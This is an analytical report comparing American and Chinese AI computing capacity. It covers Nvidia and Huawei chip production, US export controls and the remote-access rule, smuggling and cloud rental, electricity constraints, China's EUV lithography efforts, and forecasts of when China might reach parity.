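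American cloud companies also spend far more on AI data centers than their Chinese competitors. McGuire found that they were investing seven times as much at the end of 2025, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027.

The production estimates give a similar ratio for 2026. At $40,000 each, Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are worth about $236 billion. At $20,000 each, Huawei's 1.5 million are worth $30 billion, about an eighth as much. These figures are rough because prices vary by model, and Nvidia's total includes chips sold to other countries. They leave out Google's and Amazon's own chips, which would widen the gap, and China's purchases of foreign chips, which would narrow it.

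The United States has an eightfold advantage over China in spending and a 3.4-fold advantage in what each dollar buys. Multiplied together, these give about 27, close to the gap in compute. China could not close the gap just by spending more, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies invest so little mainly because they cannot get the chips. According to The Straits Times, Morgan Stanley estimates that the Chinese market could reach 646 billion yuan, or about $90 billion, by 2030. That is well under half the value of Nvidia's chips in 2026.

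### Why new chips soon dominate the total

If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips from before the start of a year make up 40% of the total at its end. After two years they make up 16%, and after three years 6%. A country's share of the total therefore moves quickly toward its share of new chips:

share at the end of the year = 0.4 × share at the start + 0.6 × share of the new chips

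Huawei makes about 80% of the AI compute produced by Chinese companies, so Chinese companies together would make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 50 million H100e that year, Chinese-made chips would be about 4% of the new compute. China has about 10% of the existing compute, so its share would fall if it added only Chinese-made chips.

Suppose China starts with 10% of the world's compute and gets 4% of the new chips, while the United States starts with 72% and gets 78%. The United States would go from having 7 times as much compute as China to 12 times as much after one year and 16 times after two. To keep its 10% share in 2026, China would need about 3 million new H100 equivalents. It makes about a third of that number and would have to get the rest from abroad.

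This somewhat conflicts with the forecasts that the American lead will shrink to about fivefold by 2030. Those forecasts can be right only if China obtains many more foreign chips than it makes, or if its factories improve much faster than Epoch AI expects.

### Huawei's faster roadmap

The best evidence for faster Chinese progress is Huawei's September 2026 roadmap. Huawei moved up the Ascend 960DT's release by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and plans new chips every year through 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the related 960PR should arrive in the third quarter of 2027 with twice the 4-bit speed previously expected.

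If Huawei delivers its planned Ascend 960 chips, some published estimates of Nvidia's lead are already out of date. Epoch AI and McGuire both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, which is the ratio between Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 quadrillion operations per second, and Huawei's Ascend 950. Rubin would be about 9 times as fast as an Ascend 960 running at the originally planned 4 quadrillion, and only a little over 4 times as fast as the faster 960PR.

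Somala and Bye accounted for the new roadmap, including its target of a sevenfold improvement over two generations, and still expect Huawei to be about four years behind in 2030. Much of the improvement comes from handling less precise numbers, which helps more with running models than with training them. Huawei also can't sell an earlier chip in large numbers without enough memory for it.

Nvidia would still have a large lead in 2028 if Huawei made faster chips than expected. The 2028 estimate assumes that Huawei mainly makes the Ascend 960, at twice the speed of the 950. If it made only the Ascend 970 instead, with the same amount of memory and seven times the speed of the 950, its output would be 3.5 times as high, and Nvidia's lead would fall from 100-fold to about 29-fold.

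### Stacked chips and other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei also plans to stack processor dies, which would let it fit more transistors into a chip without EUV machines. It calls this technique LogicFolding and reports a 54% increase in density for its first phone processor to use it, in 2026.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. Both dies in a stack must work, so if 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will. At a 12% yield, only about 1% of two-die stacks of large AI dies would work. Huawei does not plan to stack Ascend dies until 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly intends to stack its own, denser dies. LogicFolding therefore matters much more for the 2030s than for this decade.

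Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Biren, Alibaba, Baidu and MetaX, are expanding and will add to China's total, but they compete with Huawei for the same HBM. In the 2028 case, Huawei makes about 1 million H100e using 65% of CXMT's HBM supply. If the others used the remaining 35% as efficiently, China's total would be about 1.5 million H100e, still less than 2% of Nvidia's output alone.

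### Could power shortages hold back the United States?

American companies might be unable to power all the chips they buy, because a chip takes months to make, while a power plant or a new high-voltage line can take years. Blablová and Rahman list the B300's power draw as 1,200 watts, so 5.9 million of them would need about 7 gigawatts, or roughly 14 gigawatts with cooling and the rest of the data center. If 78% of those chips went to the United States, the country would need about 11 gigawatts of new supply for a single year's chips. The true figure is probably higher because Rubin chips draw more power.

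Only an extreme power shortage could erase the lead before 2030. Suppose again that the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, with 78% of the new chips going to the United States and 10% to China. Starting from a 7-fold lead, the United States would have about 7.6 times as much compute as China after a year. If half of its new chips sat idle for lack of power, it would have 5.2 times as much. If it could not switch on any of them, it would still have almost three times as much after one year and slightly more than China after two.

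Companies can also get more from the power they have. Nvidia claims that its Rubin systems do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, so replacing old chips would add compute without a new power plant. American firms could also build more data centers abroad, which would preserve their lead in chips owned but reduce the American lead in chips located in the country. The bigger danger is a power shortage that lasts into the 2030s, when China may also have better chips.

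## How much does the forecast depend on export controls?

Export controls affect the size of the American lead in the late 2020s more than who is ahead. If Nvidia could sell freely to China, the ratio of American to Chinese compute might fall by half or more, but the United States would still have several times as much. Their effect in the 2030s is much less certain, because analysts disagree about whether the controls slow China's chip industry or speed it up.

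### Four years of changing rules

The United States cut Huawei off from some advanced chips in 2019 and extended the restrictions to all of China in October 2022. From then on, American companies could not sell China any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. American toolmakers also had to withdraw their service engineers from China's advanced chip factories, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. Their foreign competitors had to withdraw only engineers with US passports.

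Later rules closed gaps that companies had found. The US banned sales of the H800 in October 2023 and of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

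The Trump administration then loosened the controls. It lifted curbs on the H20 in 2025, and on December 8 it approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

This time Beijing impeded the sales because it wanted companies to buy domestic chips. The newsletter AI Central reports that Chinese customs agents received orders to block H200s. Washington's terms required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. More Chinese buyers had American licenses by July, but deliveries were still negligible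 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

The first deliveries came in August, when Beijing began granting import licenses case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

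### The remote-access rule and the defense bill

On November 19, 2026, the United States began to restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

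The rule sets a low threshold of 12 million in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, summed over all the chips. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so the license requirement begins at about 760 H100s. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would perform 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days, about a tenth of the estimate for Kimi K3.

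The rule restricts supplying chips to the data center, not renting them out. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". An operator that ignored the deadline could presumably keep using its existing chips but might be unable to buy more. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies' own sites.

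Congress may soon go further. The annual defense bill that House Republicans released on December 8 would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, require companies to track their chips, and direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill also includes a softened version of the MATCH Act, which would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

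Earlier attempts have failed at this stage. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and supported by the White House removed a similar measure from the defense bill in 2025. The new measures have more support from both parties, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. But the executive branch decides how strictly to enforce whatever passes. In *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026), Dominic Chiu of the consultancy Eurasia Group expects Congress and the White House to clash over enforcement.

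### How much foreign compute does China get?

China has four main ways to get foreign compute. The table gives rough totals.

| Route | Amount (H100e) | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | Through early 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggling | 660,000 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Through 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Processor dies that TSMC made for Huawei | Up to 1.1 million | 2023–24 | Calculated from McGuire's count of dies |
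| Cloud rental abroad | Just over 1 million | Early 2026 | ChinaTalk |

These amounts can't simply be added up, because chips with TSMC dies also count as part of Huawei's production.

Legal imports used to supply most of China's AI chips. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, when Huawei made 200,000. Most of the Nvidia chips were H20s and H800s, and an H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e. The H200 sales of 2026 were small by comparison, since $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each.

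Evidence for smuggling comes mainly from a few very large cases. Epoch AI found nearly 300,000 H100e in indictments and investigative reports alone, which is why the lower end of its interval is so high. In customs data, the research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only $13.4 million in total. By contrast, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A crackdown on a handful of large dealers could therefore reduce smuggling a lot, at least until others replaced them.

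The third route was through TSMC, where enforcement failed to stop Huawei from ordering processor dies through intermediaries. McGuire estimates that TSMC made nearly 3 million of these dies in 2023 and 2024. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so that is enough for 1.5 million chips, or 1.1 million H100e, if every die worked and Huawei had enough memory. That total would exceed the 900,000 H100e that ChinaTalk credits to all Chinese chip designers.

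It is unclear how much of Huawei's past chip output came from Chinese factories. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made most or even all of the dies in the 910B and 910C. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis described the TSMC supply as thousands of wafers, a small amount compared with what SMIC was making for Huawei. At roughly 85 dies to a wafer, 3 million dies would take about 35,000 wafers, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. If McGuire is right, Huawei's growth so far is weak evidence of how fast Chinese factories can expand.

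The November rule targets cloud rental. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in data centers in Southeast Asia. If China lost all of this compute, ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute Chinese firms can use would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e, and the five large American companies' lead would rise from fivefold to eightfold.

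### A forecast for 2026 that policy overturned

The forecast *Where will China get its compute in 2026?* shows how much a change in policy can alter the mix of sources. Its median estimate is that China will acquire compute equal to 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 with 8-bit numbers, so the median is about 800,000 H100e and the interval is 375,000 to 1.5 million.

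| Source of compute in 2026 | Expected share | Expected amount (H100e) | Later evidence (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 60% | 480,000 | About 100,000, from Nvidia's revenue |
| Huawei chips made in China | 25% | 200,000 | 880,000, in Epoch AI's model of Huawei's production |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through intermediaries | 15% | 120,000 | No estimate yet |

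China got about a fifth of the expected H200s, while Huawei seems to have made more than four times the expected amount. The two forecast errors roughly cancel out, and the total of nearly a million H100e before smuggling is well inside the forecaster's range. Epoch AI's figure may include leftover TSMC dies and certainly includes foreign memory, so the split between domestic and foreign compute is less clear than it appears in the table.

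A forecast of China's compute has to allow for decisions by both the American and Chinese governments. The American government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but the Chinese government held them up for eight months, and Nvidia gave up on them three months later. A forecaster could hardly have foreseen this from American policy alone.

### How far would open sales move the ratio?

McGuire estimates that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute that year than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He reaches this estimate even with his high figures for Chinese production. He also considers the sale of another 4.5 million H200s in 2027.

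Three million is about 30 times as many as China seems to have bought in 2026, so it is better to treat this as a test of how sensitive the forecast is than as a likely outcome. The table adds McGuire's numbers to the earlier projection of compute located in each country, keeping the same starting shares and growth rates. China's own factories supply 1.1 million H100e in 2026 and 3 million in 2027.

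| What China adds each year | Compute ratio, end of 2026 | Log ratio | Compute ratio, end of 2027 | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only chips it makes | 12 | 1.09 | 16 | 1.20 |
| Those chips and 660,000 smuggled H100e | 10 | 1.00 | 13 | 1.11 |
| Those chips and H200s on McGuire's scale | 6 | 0.79 | 7 | 0.85 |

The H200s cut the American lead by half or more in both years, but that only keeps the ratio near its present level of about seven. China would need to import millions of chips every year just to avoid falling further behind. The 2027 estimate of Chinese output is also high, because 3 million H100e is about as much as McGuire thinks China can make a year or two later. If Chinese factories only repeated their 2026 output, the American lead without imports would be 23 to 1.

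Sales to China might also reduce American compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that the H200 competes with other American chips for factory time, memory or packaging, which are all in short supply. Some customers have offered to pay double the regular price. If every H200 sold to China took an equal amount of compute away from the United States, the ratio at the end of 2026 would be 5.7 instead of 6.2, so most of the sales' effect on the ratio comes from China's gain.

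Without any chip controls, China might buy even more. Before 2022 it provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. A fifth of the 23 million H100e that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 is 4.6 million. If the controls had ended in January 2026 and China had received that many, the American lead would be between four- and fivefold at the end of the year. If China had been able to buy freely since 2022, it would have started 2026 with more compute.

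The size of the largest training run could change more than the national totals do. McGuire points out that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the 3 million H200s equally, each would have 750,000. A company that put its whole share in one data center would have nine times the compute of Huawei's Horinger site and about half that of Colossus 2, the largest American site. In ninety days, at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, that data center could perform 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly five times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

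A temporary change in the ratio could also move the crossover year. Suppose China's stock of compute eventually grows 40% a year relative to America's. A policy that had already doubled the American lead would delay the crossover by about two years. If the relative growth is only 11% a year, the same policy would delay it by almost seven years.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic describes two futures that depend on what American policymakers do now. In the first, they tighten controls on smuggling, foreign data centers and chipmaking equipment, and stop Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models, which is known as distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, policymakers leave the loopholes open and loosen chip controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

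China does not have more compute than the United States in either scenario. Even in the second, Anthropic assumes that China has weak chip production and depends on American chips it buys, smuggles or rents. Chinese models are close to American ones in that scenario partly because of distillation, which can narrow the gap in capability without closing the gap in compute. The AI Futures Project's forecast for lax enforcement ends in near parity, not a large Chinese lead.

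The scenarios give leads in months, which can be roughly converted to compute ratios. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and nothing else affects a model's quality, a lead of 12 to 24 months is equivalent to a 4- to 17-fold advantage in compute, and a lead of three months to a 1.4-fold advantage. Better algorithms and distillation make these numbers unreliable, since Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with much less compute. Anthropic separately cites a forecast from a study that the United States would have an 11-fold advantage in compute if it strengthened its restrictions, which is within the 4- to 17-fold range.

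Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first scenario because it competes with Chinese labs, which often charge much less for their models, and needs the same scarce chips that they want to buy. It gives no probability for either scenario. Its numbers on Chinese chip production come from outside analysts and are reasonably reliable, but its scenarios are more arguments for a policy than forecasts.

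Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it would earn billions from renewed sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that giving up the Chinese market hurts the American technology industry.

### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Opponents of export controls argue that the controls have created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Developers who would have bought from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gains money to invest and feedback on its products. On this view, the controls give the United States a larger lead now but a stronger competitor later.

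The market has changed as this argument predicts. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports Huang's statement that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. The brokerage Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025 and predicted it would fall to 8% in 2026 while Huawei's rose to about half. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as the controls tightened, and that these chips now run popular models and have begun to train some.

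Production has grown too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, growing to 80,000 in 2027. According to press reports from early 2025 cited by Rhodium Group, the yield on SMIC's Ascend line doubled from 20% to 40% in about a year. American analysts have also underestimated Huawei. Feith's essay for the Hudson Institute, which supports the controls, used an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. That is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's later figure.

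Nvidia's falling market share does not prove that the controls made China's chip industry grow faster. Its share would have fallen even if Huawei's output had stayed the same, because Nvidia could sell less. Anthropic also points out that Beijing began its largest programs for domestic chips years before October 2022. No one can observe how fast the industry would have grown without the controls, and even its actual progress is hard to measure because Huawei's chips contain foreign dies and memory.

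Supporters of the controls have better evidence about the most advanced manufacturing. SMIC still can't buy EUV machines, and TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* finds that SMIC's newest process can make phone processors but isn't viable for the much larger chips used in data centers. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts Chinese processors three to five years behind TSMC's and Chinese memory three to four years behind the leaders. Chinese developers also complain about a lack of compute, and according to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called it the company's biggest constraint.

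Huawei could have lost customers when Washington lifted its ban on the H200, a better chip, but Beijing blocked it, so China would probably have protected its chipmakers to some extent even without the American controls. This weakens the claim that more American sales would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. It also weakens warnings from supporters of the controls about how much compute China would gain from those sales, since Beijing may turn most of it down. McGuire thinks China's earlier refusal to import the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic and that Beijing would accept large numbers of better chips, but the first months of H200 sales do not support this.

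For now, demand for AI chips in China exceeds supply, so Huawei would lose few sales to a few hundred thousand imported chips. Anthropic reports that an executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the worry that American chips would slow self-sufficiency. Extra demand helps Huawei only if it can get more wafers and memory, and the controls on equipment make it harder to expand the supply of both.

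In the long run, a ban on chips may therefore help Chinese manufacturers by giving them customers, while a ban on equipment limits what they can make for those customers. Equipment bans can also backfire. When the United States asked Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to stop servicing machines already in China, the toolmakers argued that Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work. But Rhodium Group found in early 2025 that continued foreign servicing gave SMIC time to improve, and considered this a serious flaw in the American strategy.

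So far, the controls have clearly taken more compute from China than they have added. Even if Huawei would have made nothing in 2026 without them, its 880,000 H100e is less than a fifth of the 4.6 million that China might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. For the controls to eventually favor China, they would have to add millions of H100e a year to its domestic production. On current estimates of Chinese memory output, that isn't possible this decade, but it becomes possible in the 2030s if China learns to make its own advanced lithography machines and memory.

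## Why might China lead in the 2030s?

China now has spare electricity but too few chips. It might lead in the 2030s if its factories can make advanced chips in large numbers, because it could power them quickly while American companies wait for new power plants and transmission lines. The Chinese state can also fund years of losses, as it did while Chinese companies caught up in other industries.

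Few analysts argue without conditions that China will lead in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project accepts the argument only if AI's decisive years fall in that decade. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts the United States ahead overall, but finds that China is advancing in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls China the only country with a credible path to self-sufficiency across the entire AI supply chain, from minerals to applications.

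### Electricity

Rhodium Group estimates that China will have enough electricity in 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centers, more than twice the capacity it projects for the United States. Much of this electricity can come from existing coal plants. China has been adding about 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year, and most of the plants run well under half the time. American developers face long queues to connect to the grid, equipment backlogs and slow permits. Rhodium Group expects these delays to prevent large additions to American data center capacity through 2030 beyond what companies have already planned.

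Inefficient chips offset most of China's advantage in electricity. Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips needs 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power. After adjusting for this, Rhodium Group finds that China's electricity could support as much compute as 110 gigawatts of Nvidia-equipped data centers. The projection for the United States is below 140 gigawatts, so the two countries would be roughly level.

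Extra electricity also adds compute only if a country has idle chips:

usable compute = the smaller of (the compute of its chips) and (the compute its electricity can run)

China is far from running out of electricity for its chips. At the Ascend's efficiency, one H100e needs about 2.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100e needs about 2 gigawatts. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e, which would need 29 to 43 gigawatts, or at most about 15% of the available supply. The AI Futures Project therefore calls the need for energy "downstream" of the need for chips.

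American companies have far more chips, so a power shortage could limit them much sooner. If Nvidia makes 100 million H100e in 2028 and 78% go to the United States, those chips would need about 75 gigawatts at the efficiency of Nvidia's B300, probably more than the country could connect in a year. If Rubin systems deliver the 5.4-fold gain in compute per megawatt that Nvidia claims, the same amount of compute would need 14 gigawatts, not much more than the 11 gigawatts for 2026's chips. The gain may be smaller for training than for other work.

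The American electricity shortage could also ease. Rhodium Group thinks investments in nuclear power, geothermal energy and long-duration storage could yield results in the 2030s, while Japan and South Korea expand production of grid equipment. China's electricity advantage may therefore be largest in the early 2030s, when China is least likely to have enough chips to use it.

### China's EUV prototype

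China's best hope of making denser chips is to build its own EUV lithography machine. A Reuters investigation found that former ASML engineers, working under fake names, had built a prototype with parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the prototype was finished in early 2025 and fills nearly an entire factory floor.

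China's prototype EUV machine produces EUV light but had not made any working chips when Reuters reported on it. Precision optics remain a major problem, according to StratNews Global. The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex demonstrated a separate EUV light source with 90% domestic components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts the output at just over 15 watts and says the company needs another three to five years to commercialize the device. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the output is far below commercial requirements and that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them,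 Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to convince Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

Earlier claims are a reason for caution. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* relayed reports that Huawei aimed to make 5-nanometer chips with EUV by 2026 and in high volume by 2027. Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source confirmed similar claims of trial production in 2025 and mass production in 2026.

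### From a working machine to mass production

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines took more than a decade to go from first demonstration to large-scale chip production. ASML shipped the demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, built a full prototype in 2010 and shipped its first high-volume machine in 2017. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) dates the first commercial electronics made with EUV to 2019. TSMC began using EUV to make 5-nanometer chips in 2020.

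AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses this history to estimate when China will make 5-nanometer chips commercially with its own EUV machines. It treats China's 2025 prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5-nanometer production. That gives a date between 2037 and 2039. A second method adds the 23 years between the founding of an EUV industry consortium in 1997 and TSMC's 5-nanometer production in 2020 to the start of China's effort. Counting from China's 2015 industrial plan gives 2038, and counting from 2021, when Huawei and others began serious work, gives 2044.

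Both methods depend on one company's experience, and China could be faster. Its engineers know that ASML tried xenon to fuel its light source before switching to tin droplets, so they can start with tin. China can also hire former ASML employees, take apart imported machines and steal trade secrets. Its national chip fund plans to invest about $48 billion in its third phase, including in lithography. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to help with simulations and with the millions of lines of code an EUV machine needs.

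But ASML had partners that China lacks. Zeiss already led the world in optics and Trumpf in lasers, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to fund the work before it made money. Chinese chipmakers prefer ASML's machines when they can get them, so domestic toolmakers don't get the factory testing they need. Even for some older types of machine, China makes less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings it uses.

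To reach mass production in 2032, China would have to do in seven years what took ASML 12 to 14. ASML may have lost a lot of time to dead ends, but it seems unlikely to have lost half. The bank UBS also considers a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce. UBS thinks China is about where ASML was in 2004, some 15 years before ASML began mass-producing EUV machines, which points to Chinese mass production in about 2041.

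Even then, China would need many machines. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese companies might want more than 100 a year, while ASML's early customers bought only tens.

### Large output without EUV

China could make many more chips without EUV. SMIC already makes 7-nanometer chips with immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. In July, The Straits Times (2026) reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that the company had delivered the first five to chip factories for testing.

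China plans to build about 20 domestic DUV machines in 2027, compared with the roughly 45 it imported each year from 2021 to 2024. The domestic machines are also designed for 28-nanometer chips, which are too coarse for competitive AI processors. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese machines to support commercial 7-nanometer production between 2032 and 2038. The July deliveries came after that forecast and make the earlier half of the range somewhat more likely.

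The AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that China could make significant numbers of domestic chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforced export controls poorly. Strict controls that also covered equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. Weak controls would allow the earlier date because China could keep buying and repairing foreign machines. The project later estimated that Chinese DUV lithography machines would barely be ready for 7-nanometer production in the early 2030s, so China would have to rely mostly on ASML's machines to make large numbers of chips that early.

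| Milestone | Forecast date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 officially, 2030 more realistically | TechSpot |
| Chinese DUV machines in high-volume production | 2028–2031 | UBS, in TrendForce |
| Commercial 7-nanometer chips from Chinese DUV machines | 2032–2038 | AI Futures Project |
| Commercial 5-nanometer chips from Chinese EUV machines | 2037–2044 | AI Futures Project |
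| Significant domestic chip output, weak controls | Early 2030s | AI Futures Project |
| Significant domestic chip output, strict controls | Late 2030s | AI Futures Project |

China could make a significant number of AI chips and still not lead. Rhodium Group calculates that if half of China's 7-nanometer capacity went to AI chips and half of the dies worked, China could make processors for just over 6 million Ascend chips in 2027. Even with enough memory for all of them, at the speed of the Ascend 950 they would provide about as much compute as 3 million Nvidia H100s. China would need about 33 times that much compute to match Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

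Huawei's stacked dies could also make up for some of the missing density. The company wants a stack of 5-nanometer-class dies to hold as many transistors per unit area by 2031 as a single die made with a 1.4-nanometer process. Epoch AI finds that export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers, but do cover some tools that Huawei needs for high yields and for adding a third layer. Even if the stacks work, they will use more power and cost more than single dies of the same density. China's spare electricity would make the extra power use less of a problem.

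### Do other industries show that China can catch up?

China has caught up quickly in ordinary chips. Its share of world production of mature chips, which use older processes, rose from about 17% in 2015 to 40% in 2025, and Rhodium Group expects it to reach about half by the end of the decade. China's memory industry has grown even faster. In 2015 China imported all its memory, but CXMT now has more than 16% of world capacity for DRAM, the main kind of working memory, up from 10% in 2024. YMTC has 13% of the NAND storage chip market.

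CSIS argues that China might bypass EUV, as its companies have skipped earlier technologies in other industries. It points out that Chinese companies came to lead in electric vehicles without mastering combustion engines, and that Huawei grew by selling internet-based telephone equipment instead of traditional switches. One Chinese project would produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, but Tom's Hardware says this would need a ring 100 to 150 meters around and remains academic.

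These precedents are a poor guide to leading-edge chips. A company making mature chips can buy most of its machines abroad, and a 28-nanometer chip that works well enough in a car this year will still do so in five years. An AI chip has to compete with new Nvidia designs almost every year. China had a chance to enter the electric vehicle market while it was new, but in EUV it must catch up with a company that has 5,100 suppliers and whose machines have more than 100,000 components.

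China's record in lithography, the most relevant precedent, is poor. The state-backed toolmaker SMEE, founded in 2002, built a prototype for 90-nanometer chips in 2011, but the AI Futures Project finds that it has had no commercial sales since. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* reports that China made its 7-nanometer chips with stockpiled ASML machines. State money has not produced competitive machines in more than two decades, although Chinese chipmakers had less reason to buy domestic ones before the export controls.

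China is doing better in other chipmaking equipment. Its five largest toolmakers' sales have grown about 36% a year since mid-2024, while the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China have fallen 3% a year. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the Chinese market, according to Rhodium Group.

### How long would catching up take?

The crossover year depends on the size of the gap and on how much faster China's compute grows than America's:

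years to parity = log ratio ÷ base-10 logarithm of China's relative growth

Relative growth is China's yearly growth factor divided by America's. If China's compute triples in a year while America's doubles, relative growth is 1.5. At that rate, China would close a tenfold deficit in about 5.7 years (log 10 ÷ log 1.5).

| Relative growth per year | Fivefold gap | Sevenfold gap | Tenfold gap | 25-fold gap |
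|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 16.9 years | 20.4 years | 24.2 years | 33.8 years |
| 1.25 | 7.2 years | 8.7 years | 10.3 years | 14.4 years |
| 1.5 | 4.0 years | 4.8 years | 5.7 years | 7.9 years |

China's relative growth has recently been below 1, so the gap has been widening. The five large American companies raised their share of world compute from 63% to 71% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while China's share fell. Even if China's share had stayed constant, its relative growth would have been only about 0.93 per year. Rhodium Group also finds that American companies spent five times as much on AI data centers as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

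Huawei's production is growing fast, but more slowly than the world's. Its output of computing power has probably grown only 1.5- to 1.7-fold in 2026, compared with about 2.5-fold a year worldwide, because many of its new chips are slower than the Ascend 910C.

China's outlook is better for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's lead over Huawei's output of these chips shrinks from about 200-fold in 2026 to about 100-fold in 2028. Huawei's output of them therefore grows about 1.4-fold a year relative to Nvidia's. At that pace, it would match Nvidia's yearly production around 2041.

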